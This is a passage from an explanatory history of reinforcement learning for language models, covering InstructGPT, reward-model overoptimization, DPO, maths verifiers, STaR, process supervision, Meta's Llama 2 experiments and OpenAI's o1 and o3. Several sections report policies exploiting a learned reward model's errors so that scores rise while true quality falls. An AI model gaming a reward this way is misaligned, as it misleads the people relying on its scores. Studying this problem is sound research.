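This fits the proposed cycle unusually well, because the researchers published the failure, the diagnosis and the intended repair before they got the better result. They changed the labelling more than the algorithm, but they also used larger models, so the experiments don't show how much the better labels contributed. Collecting the feedback took thousands of hours of labellers' time, which left Stiennon and colleagues unable to test whether spending the same effort on writing good summaries for the model to imitate would have worked as well.

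### InstructGPT and its budget

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, moved from summaries to the wide range of requests customers sent to OpenAI. They started from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and two smaller versions. A team of about 40 contractors wrote model answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. For each of 33,000 prompts, contractors then ranked four to nine of the models' answers. Each ranking contains 6 to 36 pairs, which implies between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons in total, many of them overlapping. Finally, they used PPO with a KL penalty to train the policy against a 6-billion-parameter reward model.

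Labellers preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons (±3 points). They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with only 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3. Some of the gain came from training the model to imitate the contractors' answers. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to a model trained only that way in 73% of comparisons, which better measures what RL added.

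The RL was cheap. In petaflop/s-days, each of which is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations a second, OpenAI's budgets compare as follows:

| Training run | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, pretraining | 3,640 |
| OpenAI Five, RL on Dota 2 | 770 |
| InstructGPT (175 billion parameters), RL | 60 |
| InstructGPT (175 billion parameters), imitation | 4.9 |

RL used about a sixtieth as much compute as pretraining, and a thirteenth as much as OpenAI had used three years earlier to train a system to play a video game. Even the RL total includes some ordinary pretraining updates, which Ouyang and colleagues mixed in because RL alone had lowered the model's scores on several public benchmarks.

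Ouyang and colleagues presented the low cost as a strength. They argued that, at least for OpenAI's customers, spending more on this kind of training would be a better investment than training larger models. This fits the cycle, since they used a published result to argue for more investment. But they did not argue for longer RL runs, and there was already some evidence that longer runs would do harm.

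### The peak

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties and asked people to judge the summaries. Quality improved at first, then fell with more optimisation against the reward model. Eventually, people judged the summaries with higher reward model scores to be worse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much for so many experiments, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised against one of the smaller models and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

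One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When the system generated 10 answers and kept the one that a small reward model scored highest, it chose "A sponge". With 100 answers, it chose a muddled one about a tornado. The small model's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000 answers, the gold score on this riddle recovered. Results on single questions are noisy, but the average gold score over many questions rose and then fell smoothly as the number of answers grew.

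For RL, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL divergence from the starting model}}$$

This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the strength of the KL penalty. Roughly, $\alpha$ is the gain for each unit of distance, and $\beta$ is how quickly the reward model's errors eat into it. The slope of the curve is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, which is zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, round numbers chosen for illustration:

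| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | True improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 (peak) | 20 | 1.79 |
| 9 | 80 | 1.10 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |

Whatever the two constants are, the curve implies that a policy at twice the peak distance keeps only 61% of the best improvement, and that at 2.7 times the distance it keeps none. In runs without a KL penalty, $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. A run that peaked after 1,000 steps would therefore lose all its improvement by about step 2,700. With ten times the compute, the policy would end up far worse than it started, even though the score used in training would have kept rising.

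Two obvious remedies, a KL penalty and a larger policy, did little. In these experiments the penalty acted like early stopping and gave no better result at any given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the settings. A 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same distance as a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less. A larger reward model did help, lowering $\beta$ while leaving $\alpha$ about the same. In the example above, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 would raise the peak from 1.79 to 3.09.

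Collecting fresh labels during training should also help, as it had in Pong. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to a run that stops several times to collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model. If the constants stay the same each time, four rounds put the peak four times as far away and make it four times as high. But every increase in compute would then require more human labelling, and nobody knew how much more. More comparisons gave better results, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the size of the dataset.

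The gold model stood in for human labellers, so the experiments left out the mistakes that real labellers make, such as rewarding copied sentences. Overoptimization could be worse with real people. It is a good reason to have kept RL compute small, though the InstructGPT paper doesn't explain how OpenAI chose the length of its run.

### Doing without RL

Outside the large companies, the more immediate problem was getting RL to work. PPO requires four models (the policy, the frozen starting model, the reward model and a critic), and the policy has to keep generating text throughout training. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert recalls that many groups were struggling to reproduce the method in early 2023. Most openly available "aligned" models at the time had learned only by imitation.

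Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the RL. Their method, DPO, starts from a known result: for any reward $r$, the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is again the strength of the penalty and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

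$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Calculating $Z(x)$ would mean adding up every possible answer. But the reward model's loss only uses the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(\text{preferred})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{preferred})} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected})}\right)$$

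Relative to the starting model, training makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order get more weight. The dataset already contains all the answers, so training requires no rollouts. It also uses no separate reward model or critic.

With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones 61% of the time, while PPO's did so 57% of the time. In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, and some of the PPO baselines were weak. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues tested a publicly available PPO model and found no setting in which it beat an untuned base model. The results are good evidence that DPO worked better than PPO as outsiders were able to run it, but not necessarily better than PPO as run by the people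 who had built InstructGPT.

According to Lambert, people found the right settings for DPO, including surprisingly low learning rates, only around autumn 2023. Openly available models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then made the method popular. After DPO worked on a model with 70 billion parameters, debate grew over whether RL was needed, and Interconnects took up the question in *Do we need RL for RLHF?* (RLHF is RL from human feedback). In *Life after DPO*, Lambert (2024) expected more DPO models than any other kind, because the method was simple and ran on existing training software.

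The doubt was reasonable at the time. The advantage of RL is that the policy can try new answers and learn from their scores, but this helps little if the scores are only reliable near the starting model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a 2024 follow-up, used GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality and found that DPO and similar methods fit the same rising and falling curve as RL. Since quality also peaked without RL, the obstacle was probably the learned preferences more than the algorithm. If a program could check the answers, as in mathematics, the reward would not depend on a network's prediction of what people like.

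## Maths problems with checkable answers, 2021 to mid-2024

Two datasets released in 2021 made it possible to score a language model's maths with a short program. Both were built mainly to measure a skill that larger models still lacked. But the training problems also came with answers, so the same program could compute a reward without human judgement.

### MATH and GSM8K

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. In one problem, Tom has one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the task is to count the different groups of two he can choose. One pair is all yellow and six pairs have two different colours, so the answer is 7. Every solution puts its final answer in a marked box, so a program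 can find it and compare it with the right one, counting 1/2 and 0.5 as equal.

Models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. Six university students had an hour to try 20 of the problems without a calculator. One who disliked maths got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18. The models' scores improved slowly with size. Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated from this trend to estimate that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, and concluded that progress would need new algorithms.

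OpenAI released GSM8K, a dataset of primary-school maths word problems, in October 2021. For the accompanying paper, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) hired people to write about 8,500 problems, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. In one, Jeff and Brad split 100 dollars, Jeff gets four times as much as Brad, and the solver must find Jeff's share, which is 80 dollars. Solutions take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Cobbe and colleagues chose problems that were difficult but not intractable for large models, so that progress would be visible. This level of difficulty also suits RL, which needs the model to succeed some of the time.

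Writing out the working before answering raised models' accuracy on GSM8K but lowered it on MATH. On GSM8K, a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model scored 20.6% with written working and 5.2% when trained to give the answer immediately. On MATH's competition problems, the models' steps were probably wrong so often that they hurt accuracy more than they helped.

### Choosing the best of 100 answers

Cobbe and colleagues used the answers to train a verifier, not as a reward for RL. The verifier is a network that estimates whether a solution is correct. They first fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the human-written solutions for two passes through the training set. This model then generated 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program marked each one right or wrong by its final answer. The verifier learned to predict those marks. At test time, the model generated 100 solutions to a new problem,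 and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest.

The procedure produces nearly 750,000 marked solutions without the human labelling that OpenAI's summarisation work had needed. Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, give these scores for GPT-3 on GSM8K:

| Model size | Fine-tuned, one answer | Verifier chooses |
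|---|---|---|
| 6 billion parameters | 20% | 39% |
| 175 billion parameters | 31% | 55% |

Adding the verifier improved the small model more than making the model about 30 times larger did. OpenAI also gave some of the problems to a small group of children aged 9 to 12, who scored 60%. Its best system scored 55% on the same problems.

The verifier was trained on objective marks, but it was still a learned network and could score wrong solutions highly. With the 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose as the verifier chose from more solutions, up to about 400, and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that a longer search turned up more of these highly scored wrong solutions. Gao and colleagues measured the same kind of peak for preference models a year later.

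The verifier worked better when it estimated the chance of success after every token, not only at the end. This mattered for later RL because a critic in PPO does the same job, so an RL run can use a verifier already trained on maths as its critic.

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning alone would need a model with 10¹⁶ parameters to reach 80% on GSM8K. *TinyGSM* (2023) reported 81.5% with a 1.3-billion-parameter model and a verifier. The model alone reached 68.2% after training on synthetic problems with Python solutions written by GPT-3.5, and the verifier added the rest. The 2021 forecast was too high by a factor of several million because it assumed that only the model's size would change.

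### Generate, keep what works, retrain

Selecting answers at test time leaves the model itself unchanged. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used the answer key to improve the model, with this loop:

1. Show the model a few worked examples, then have it write reasoning and an answer for every training problem.
2. Keep the solutions whose final answers are right.
3. For each failed problem, reveal the right answer as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads to it. Keep the reasoning if it gets there, and delete the hint.
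4. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on everything kept.
5. Repeat with the new model until accuracy stops rising.

The starting model was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of common sense rose from 36.6% to 72.5%, almost matching a GPT-3 model 30 times larger that had been fine-tuned to answer directly. On GSM8K, its accuracy rose only from 3.1% to 10.7%.

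Step 3 is there because a problem the model never solves contributes nothing to training. Without hints, the model made little progress on adding numbers of a given length until it could add numbers one digit shorter. With hints, its accuracy on two-digit sums went from under 1% to 32% in one round. The hints made little difference on GSM8K. GPT-2 was too weak to start the loop, even on arithmetic.

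STaR is a form of expert iteration, a term from earlier work on games. It trains the model on its own correct solutions, much as AlphaZero trained on the better moves found by its search. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) describes a related loop for formal proofs. The system wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step, and learned to solve several competition problems, including two adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

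Expert iteration looks like ordinary fine-tuning, but it is closely related to the policy gradient. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and there is no baseline, the policy gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[\text{answer is right}]\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Only the correct rollouts change the parameters, just as fine-tuning on them would. Zelikman and colleagues therefore describe STaR as an approximation to policy-gradient RL.

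In practice, GRPO gives wrong answers a negative advantage, which makes them less likely, while expert iteration leaves them out of its training data. Expert iteration also takes many training steps on one large batch of solutions, often restarting from the pretrained model each round, while policy-gradient methods collect new rollouts after every few updates.

Filtering can also change how much each problem counts. If training keeps one correct solution per problem, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time counts as much as one it always solves, once a correct solution has been found. In the formula above, only one rollout in a hundred on the harder problem would contribute.

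### Marking the answer or marking the steps

A model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning. In one GSM8K problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. A model correctly worked out 6 a day, then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are 2 days in a day, but still reached the right answer, 12. Training on final answers, known as outcome supervision, reinforces the whole solution, including the faulty steps. Process supervision instead gives feedback on each step.

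Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two at DeepMind with a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Their outcome reward model was a verifier like OpenAI's. For the process reward model, people marked the first serious mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 labelled steps. Uesato and colleagues used the reward models both to choose among 96 solutions and to pick training examples for expert iteration. They also measured how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step:

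| Training | How the system chose its answer | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then RL on outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
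| Imitation, then RL on process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Final-answer accuracy was nearly the same for each kind of feedback. The expert iteration in the first row used only a handful of written solutions, as examples in the prompt, but its accuracy almost matched that of a model trained on thousands. Its reasoning was faulty more often, although the estimates in the last column are noisy.

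More surprisingly, the outcome reward model had learned to judge steps. Its predictions matched the human labels for steps 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suggested that a network finds it easier to recognise a bad step than to work out the answer. They warned that the result might be specific to maths problems, where wrong reasoning seldom leads to the right answer.

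In May 2023, OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) reported that process supervision clearly outperformed outcome supervision. It used a model from the GPT-4 family and the harder MATH dataset. People labelled each step of about 75,000 solutions as good, bad or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels, about 80 times as many as DeepMind's. Each reward model then chose the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The process reward model got 78.2% right, the outcome reward model 72.4%, and a majority vote 69.6%.

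That comparison was not quite fair, because the two reward models had trained on different solutions. Labellers had mostly seen wrong solutions that an earlier reward model rated highly, which are the most useful to correct. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which their large process reward model replaced the labellers. This let both kinds of feedback cover the same solutions, and process supervision still did better.

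The results from DeepMind and OpenAI are compatible. When a problem takes three easy steps, it is nearly possible to locate the mistake from a wrong final answer. A competition solution may have many more steps, and it is hard to tell from a single mark at the end which of them failed. OpenAI also had a stronger model and far more labels. Lightman and colleagues list all three differences, and their small-scale result suggests that model size was not the main one.

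But Lightman and colleagues used their reward models only to choose answers, and did no RL on the model that wrote the solutions. Some of them were in MathGen, an OpenAI team that later contributed to o1. Uesato and colleagues did use RL, and found that the two reward models performed about equally well. So by mid-2023 there was good evidence that process supervision makes better verifiers for hard problems, but hardly any evidence that it makes a better reward for RL. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) added the safety argument that process supervision trains a model to reason in ways that people approve of.

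Later large RL runs mostly did not reward individual steps. DeepSeek, for example, rewarded correct final answers and avoided neural reward models for reasoning. One reason was the work needed to score each step. *MM-PRM* (2025) notes that labelling steps by hand is slow and needs experts. Researchers found they could avoid hand labelling by having a model continue a solution several times from a given step and counting how often it reaches the right answer, but this multiplies the number of rollouts.

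The more serious objection is that a process reward model's scores are again a neural network's estimates. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on these scores can exploit the model's systematic errors, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that this brings back the weakness that checkable answers had removed. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that existing process reward models typically failed on maths harder than GSM8K and MATH. This is a problem for RL, which is meant to take the policy beyond the problems it started with.

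### Two attempts with Llama 2

By 2023 all the parts for RL with checkable rewards existed, and researchers at Meta combined them on Llama 2, the company's open model. Ross Taylor, who led work on reasoning there, described the unpublished attempt in a conference talk, AI Engineer's *Scaling to Long Horizons* (2026). Taylor had earlier worked on Galactica, a 2022 science model that could write its working between special tags, and wanted to see what would happen if RL optimised that working.

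The team continued Llama 2's pretraining on maths and science, because its original training data was weak on maths. They then ran PPO with verifiable rewards, with the critic initialised from a strong outcome reward model. Taylor recalls that this gave the best results on maths and reasoning at the time, by Meta's internal measurements. Unlike OpenAI's later o1 and DeepSeek's later R1, the model did not improve when it spent more tokens thinking, and it did not question its own work or go back and try another approach.

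This is a recollection, without published scores, from someone who already knew the outcome. In March 2024, Havrilla and colleagues published a comparison, also on Llama 2, of expert iteration, PPO and a third method, which trained the model on steps labelled good or bad and then asked it for good ones. After fine-tuning on human solutions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 48% on GSM8K. PPO and the third method each raised that to 51%, and expert iteration raised it to 53%.

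RL helped a model that had not seen the human solutions far more than one that had. PPO raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 3% to 41%, which suggests that the model was already capable of much of what fine-tuning taught. Adding partial rewards for intermediate steps did not improve the final results.

Havrilla and colleagues also gave each model 96 attempts per problem and counted the problems it solved at least once. The fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model solved 84%, compared with 85% after PPO and 88% after expert iteration. RL had mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. Havrilla and colleagues attributed this to a lack of exploration, meaning that the models kept producing the kinds of solution they knew from pretraining and fine-tuning.

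### Why the gains ran out

Taylor attributes the missing behaviour to weaker base models, less RL compute and shorter context windows (the amount of text a model can handle at once). The small supply of problems is another possible cause.

The base model is the best-supported explanation. Uesato and colleagues ran essentially the STaR loop with a 70-billion-parameter model, which reached 63.6% on GSM8K without majority voting, compared with 10.7% for GPT-J. Most of that gap existed before the loop started, since simple prompting gave 45.7% with the larger model and 3.1% with GPT-J. DeepMind sampled many more solutions per problem, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but the extra sampling could not explain a 43-point difference that existed before the loop. Taylor's team had tried to improve their base model with extra maths and still saw no reflection, so either the extra maths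 was not enough or something else was missing too.

Llama 2's context window was about 4,000 tokens. That seems ample for GSM8K, where OpenAI had capped solutions at 400 tokens, so a model could have written a solution and checked it several times. The limit may have been a real obstacle on competition problems, because a model might not have had room to make a long attempt, reject it and try again. Taylor doesn't say which problems the team used, so it's hard to tell how often the limit mattered.

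GSM8K and MATH together have about 15,000 training problems, so a run as long as DeepSeek's would go through them 22 times. But Havrilla's PPO runs peaked after about 60,000 rollouts. At four rollouts per question, that is only two passes through GSM8K, so repetition is unlikely to have caused the plateau. The problems may have been too easy, since a model gains little from stopping to reconsider a calculation with only a few steps.

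Too little compute is the hardest explanation to judge. The PPO runs used about a ninetieth as many rollouts as DeepSeek's. Expert iteration used about 1.4 million (two rounds of 96 attempts at every GSM8K training question), over a quarter of DeepSeek's total, and still levelled off. More rollouts of the same kind would probably not have helped these models much. Much longer rollouts on harder problems might have, but only with a model able to use them. In Interconnects' *Interviewing Ross Taylor on the state of AI*, from 2025, Taylor similarly complained that most open research on reasoning since R1 had been unhelpful because it lacked the compute to show the effects of the underlying model and of more training iterations.

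This episode counts partly against the proposed cycle. The datasets came before the gains they measured, but no new algorithm was obviously missing. Meta was already training with PPO and checkable rewards. In early 2024, DeepSeek introduced GRPO with its DeepSeekMath model. GRPO reduced the compute this training needed by dropping the critic, which Taylor's team had considered important. Taylor concluded that OpenAI could see results that researchers working with Llama 2 could not, because it had a model at the level of GPT-4 before anyone else.

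## OpenAI's o1 and o3, 2023 to April 2025

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a language model it had trained with RL to write a long chain of thought before answering. The company published test scores and two graphs but almost nothing about the method. Most of what outsiders know about the preceding years comes from the researchers, who spoke after they knew the work had succeeded.

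### Early attempts and the MathGen team

Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, recalls in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that the company began experimenting with test-time compute around 2020 and started developing reasoning in earnest in 2021.

*Learning to Reason with LLMs* (El-Kishky, Ren and Parascandolo, 2024), a talk by three of o1's developers, included slides that Parascandolo had made after joining OpenAI in 2021. In one example, a shop sells 29 bags of potatoes in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, and each bag weighs 7 kilograms. GPT-3 gave the total weight as 46 kilograms, which is the number of bags. When Parascandolo asked it to think first, it calculated 203 kilograms for the morning and 119 for the afternoon, then added them to get the correct total of 322.

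This took no training, but it was unreliable and the model couldn't keep it up for long. Parascandolo and McGrew both say this is because people rarely write down their inner monologue, so a base model's training data contains few examples of someone trying an idea, dropping it and trying another. That is a good argument for RL, which doesn't need such examples.

In July 2023, Hunter Lightman described the work of OpenAI's MathGen team in a talk published by the company. He said the internet is full of lists of things to do in San Francisco but has far fewer solutions to hard maths problems. The team wanted to strengthen the weak signal from those solutions, and hoped that language models might eventually solve problems no person had solved. GPT-4 already got about 92% of GSM8K right, so the team had moved on to the MATH benchmark. Its best result on MATH still came from its process-supervision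 study, not from RL.

OpenAI's list of o1 contributors includes Lightman, Karl Cobbe, Vineet Kosaraju and Ilya Sutskever, who had all worked on that process-supervision study, among the "foundational contributors". Jerry Tworek was the overall lead, and the other leaders included Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, who had worked on the Dota project. The MathGen team continued after o1. Alexander Wei, who worked on OpenAI's 2025 entry for the International Mathematical Olympiad, told Scientific American that he was a member.

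### What convinced the researchers

In *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, a Sequoia Capital interview from soon after the release, Lightman admits he had doubts. He had spent most of two and a half years trying to improve models' maths, partly by building specialised systems. Then, after "a bunch of fixes and changes", a model trained with the new method scored higher than any of them.

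Lightman read the model's chains of thought and saw that when it got stuck, it would write that something was wrong and go back to look for a better path. The team called this backtracking. He had not expected it from a system that only predicts one token after another. Ross Taylor's team at Meta had failed to get Llama 2 to do it.

Noam Brown had built programs that played poker and Diplomacy. He says in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* that letting such programs think before acting helped as much as making the model 1,000 to 100,000 times bigger. At OpenAI, he and his colleagues discussed at length how to make a language model backtrack, and eventually decided to try having it think for longer, at least as a baseline. The model began to backtrack and correct itself without anyone designing it to, and Brown concluded that this simple approach could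 go much further.

Ilge Akkaya, who had joined OpenAI to work on robotics, says the approach was not obvious "for the longest time". Akkaya was encouraged when the model got stuck on a maths problem and tried something else, because that behaviour might be useful outside maths too.

Brown told Latent Space that progress was gradual but that by October or November 2023 he had seen "very conclusive signs of life". This fits press coverage from the time. In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, Reuters reported that researchers had warned the board about a discovery called Q*. An anonymous source said that, given vast computing resources, the model could solve some maths problems at the level of primary-school pupils. Reuters could not verify this.

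GPT-4 could already solve most of GSM8K, so primary-school maths was no longer remarkable in itself. If the report was right, the excitement must have been about how the model had learned, or how quickly it was improving. Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026) later described Tworek as having worked on Q* before it became Strawberry, an internal code name, and then o1. Lightman says the name was chosen because somebody in the room was eating strawberries when the project needed one.

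### From a result to a larger budget

Brown's account supports the claim that a result justified a larger run. He says OpenAI recognised the early signs and then invested heavily in scaling up the method. The decision was controversial because computing power was scarce, and giving more to reasoning left less for other work. Some colleagues doubted that the method would generalise. One who left for a rival laboratory before o1's release thought the company was overrating it.

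These recollections come from someone who shares the credit, and they include no budget figures. Brown also told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI's leaders had been convinced that something in this direction had to work and had kept investing through early setbacks, so some of the money came before the result. OpenAI probably funded the experiments because its leaders believed in the approach, then funded the scaling because of the result, although most of its resources were still going to pretraining.

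The algorithmic step in the cycle is harder to check. Lightman doesn't name the fixes, and a speaker in the October 2024 talk guessed that there had been "hundreds of failures" but described none. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the result came from one fix or many small ones.

People outside OpenAI also cannot tell how much of the success came from the method and how much from the base model. Brown thinks the same approach would have achieved almost nothing with GPT-2, and McGrew and Parascandolo both describe GPT-3's limits in similar terms. But when the interviewer suggested that better base models and data might explain the whole success, Brown disagreed, citing repeated rounds of experiments. His view is plausible, but OpenAI has not published an experiment applying o1's training to a series of older base models.

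### The scores and the two graphs

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compared o1 with GPT-4o, the company's leading conventional model, on tests that included Codeforces problems and GPQA Diamond. Codeforces is a competitive programming site that rates its users with a version of Elo, and GPQA Diamond is a set of science questions written to be hard even for experts.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
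|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one answer | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| MATH | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| GPQA Diamond, physics | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% |

The main text of the announcement gives GPT-4o's AIME score as 12% rather than 9.3%, but both are far below o1's 74%. Choosing the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score by only four points, so occasional careless mistakes were not its only problem.

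The improvement was 33 points in physics but less than 8 in biology, perhaps because reasoning at length helps less when a question depends on knowing a fact. On some writing tasks, people did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o. Comparing o1 with GPT-4o doesn't isolate the effect of RL, since OpenAI ran o1 at its highest test-time compute setting and didn't say which base model it started from.

The graphs mattered more to other researchers than the scores did. Both showed o1's accuracy on AIME rising with compute, one with compute spent on RL training and the other with compute spent answering. The horizontal axes were logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplied the compute by a fixed factor. The points rose in roughly a straight line:

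$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} C$$

Here $C$ is compute and $b$ is the number of percentage points gained from each tenfold increase in compute. Suppose $b$ is 20 and the model scores 40% with 1 unit of compute. It would score 60% with 10 units and 80% with 100, so the first 20-point gain takes 9 extra units and the second takes 90. If results follow a straight line on this kind of graph, a laboratory that can keep multiplying its compute will make steady progress, but one that can only add fixed amounts will see its gains shrink rapidly. The line can't continue past 100%, which it would reach here at 1,000 units, and a real curve would flatten before that.

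Even so, the training graph gave a reason to spend more on RL. OpenAI measured the accuracy of the model's answers to exam questions, and it was still rising at the right-hand edge of the graph, with no sign of the peak that Gao and colleagues had found with learned reward models.

But the compute axes had no numbers, so readers couldn't tell how much compute further gains would take. Suppose a graph shows a 40-point rise. If its axis covers a factor of 100, each tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points, and another 20 points would take ten times as much compute. If the axis covers a factor of 100,000, each tenfold increase adds only 8 points, and another 20 would take about 316 times as much. The two graphs could look identical, even though another 20 points would be a sensible goal in the first case and might be impossible in the second.

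Without the missing numbers, readers also can't tell how large the RL run was compared with pretraining, which matters a great deal for how much room there was to grow. Nor can they calculate how much training compute a given amount of thinking could replace. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, concluded from the graphs that one could replace the other "surprisingly well", but OpenAI's graphs show only that both kinds of compute helped on one exam with few questions. Jones could show that one replaced the other in Hex because he reported both quantities.

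### o3 in December 2024

OpenAI previewed o3, the successor to o1, in December 2024. Its most striking result was on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. GPT-4o had scored 5%. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported that o3 scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute.

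The extra compute went into more attempts at each puzzle, not longer thinking. In the cheaper setting, o3 made 6 attempts per puzzle and wrote 33.5 million tokens across all the puzzles. In the expensive one, it made 1,024 attempts per puzzle and wrote 5.7 billion tokens. Both come to about 56,000 tokens per attempt. This part of the result therefore measures the effect of more attempts, which was about 5 points for each tenfold increase. By ARC Prize's later estimate, the price rose from roughly $26 to $4,560 a puzzle, while the foundation had paid people about $5.

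ARC Prize wrote that no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 to these scores, and that further progress depended on new ideas. It suggested that o3 might search through many possible chains of thought while another model judges them, a little like AlphaZero, but called this speculation. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the puzzles in the public training set. ARC Prize had no version without that training to test, so it couldn't tell how much the training had helped.

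### Contest strategies and further training

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (February 2025) shows more clearly what further RL could replace. It focuses on the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. For the 2024 contest, OpenAI continued o1's RL training on programming problems, producing a model called o1-ioi, and built an elaborate system around it.

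Each IOI problem has several subtasks that earn points separately. The system generated 10,000 programs for every subtask. It had the model write random test inputs, then grouped programs that gave the same outputs on all of them. It ranked the groups with a formula that combined a learned estimate of quality with the test results, using weights that OpenAI had tuned on earlier contests. The system then submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the same limit as human contestants, starting with the hardest subtasks.

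o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, around the middle of the field. If its fifty submissions had been chosen at random, it would have averaged 156. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions and dropped the selection strategy, it scored 362, just above the threshold for a gold medal. So o1-ioi could often write a good enough program, and its main difficulty was identifying which one to submit.

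An o3 model later scored 396 on the same problems with only 50 submissions. It attempted each problem as a whole 1,024 times, and OpenAI submitted the 50 attempts that had used the most test-time compute. On Codeforces, where OpenAI tested an earlier o3 checkpoint, the ratings separate the contributions better:

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 |
| o1-ioi (more RL on programming) | 1,807 |
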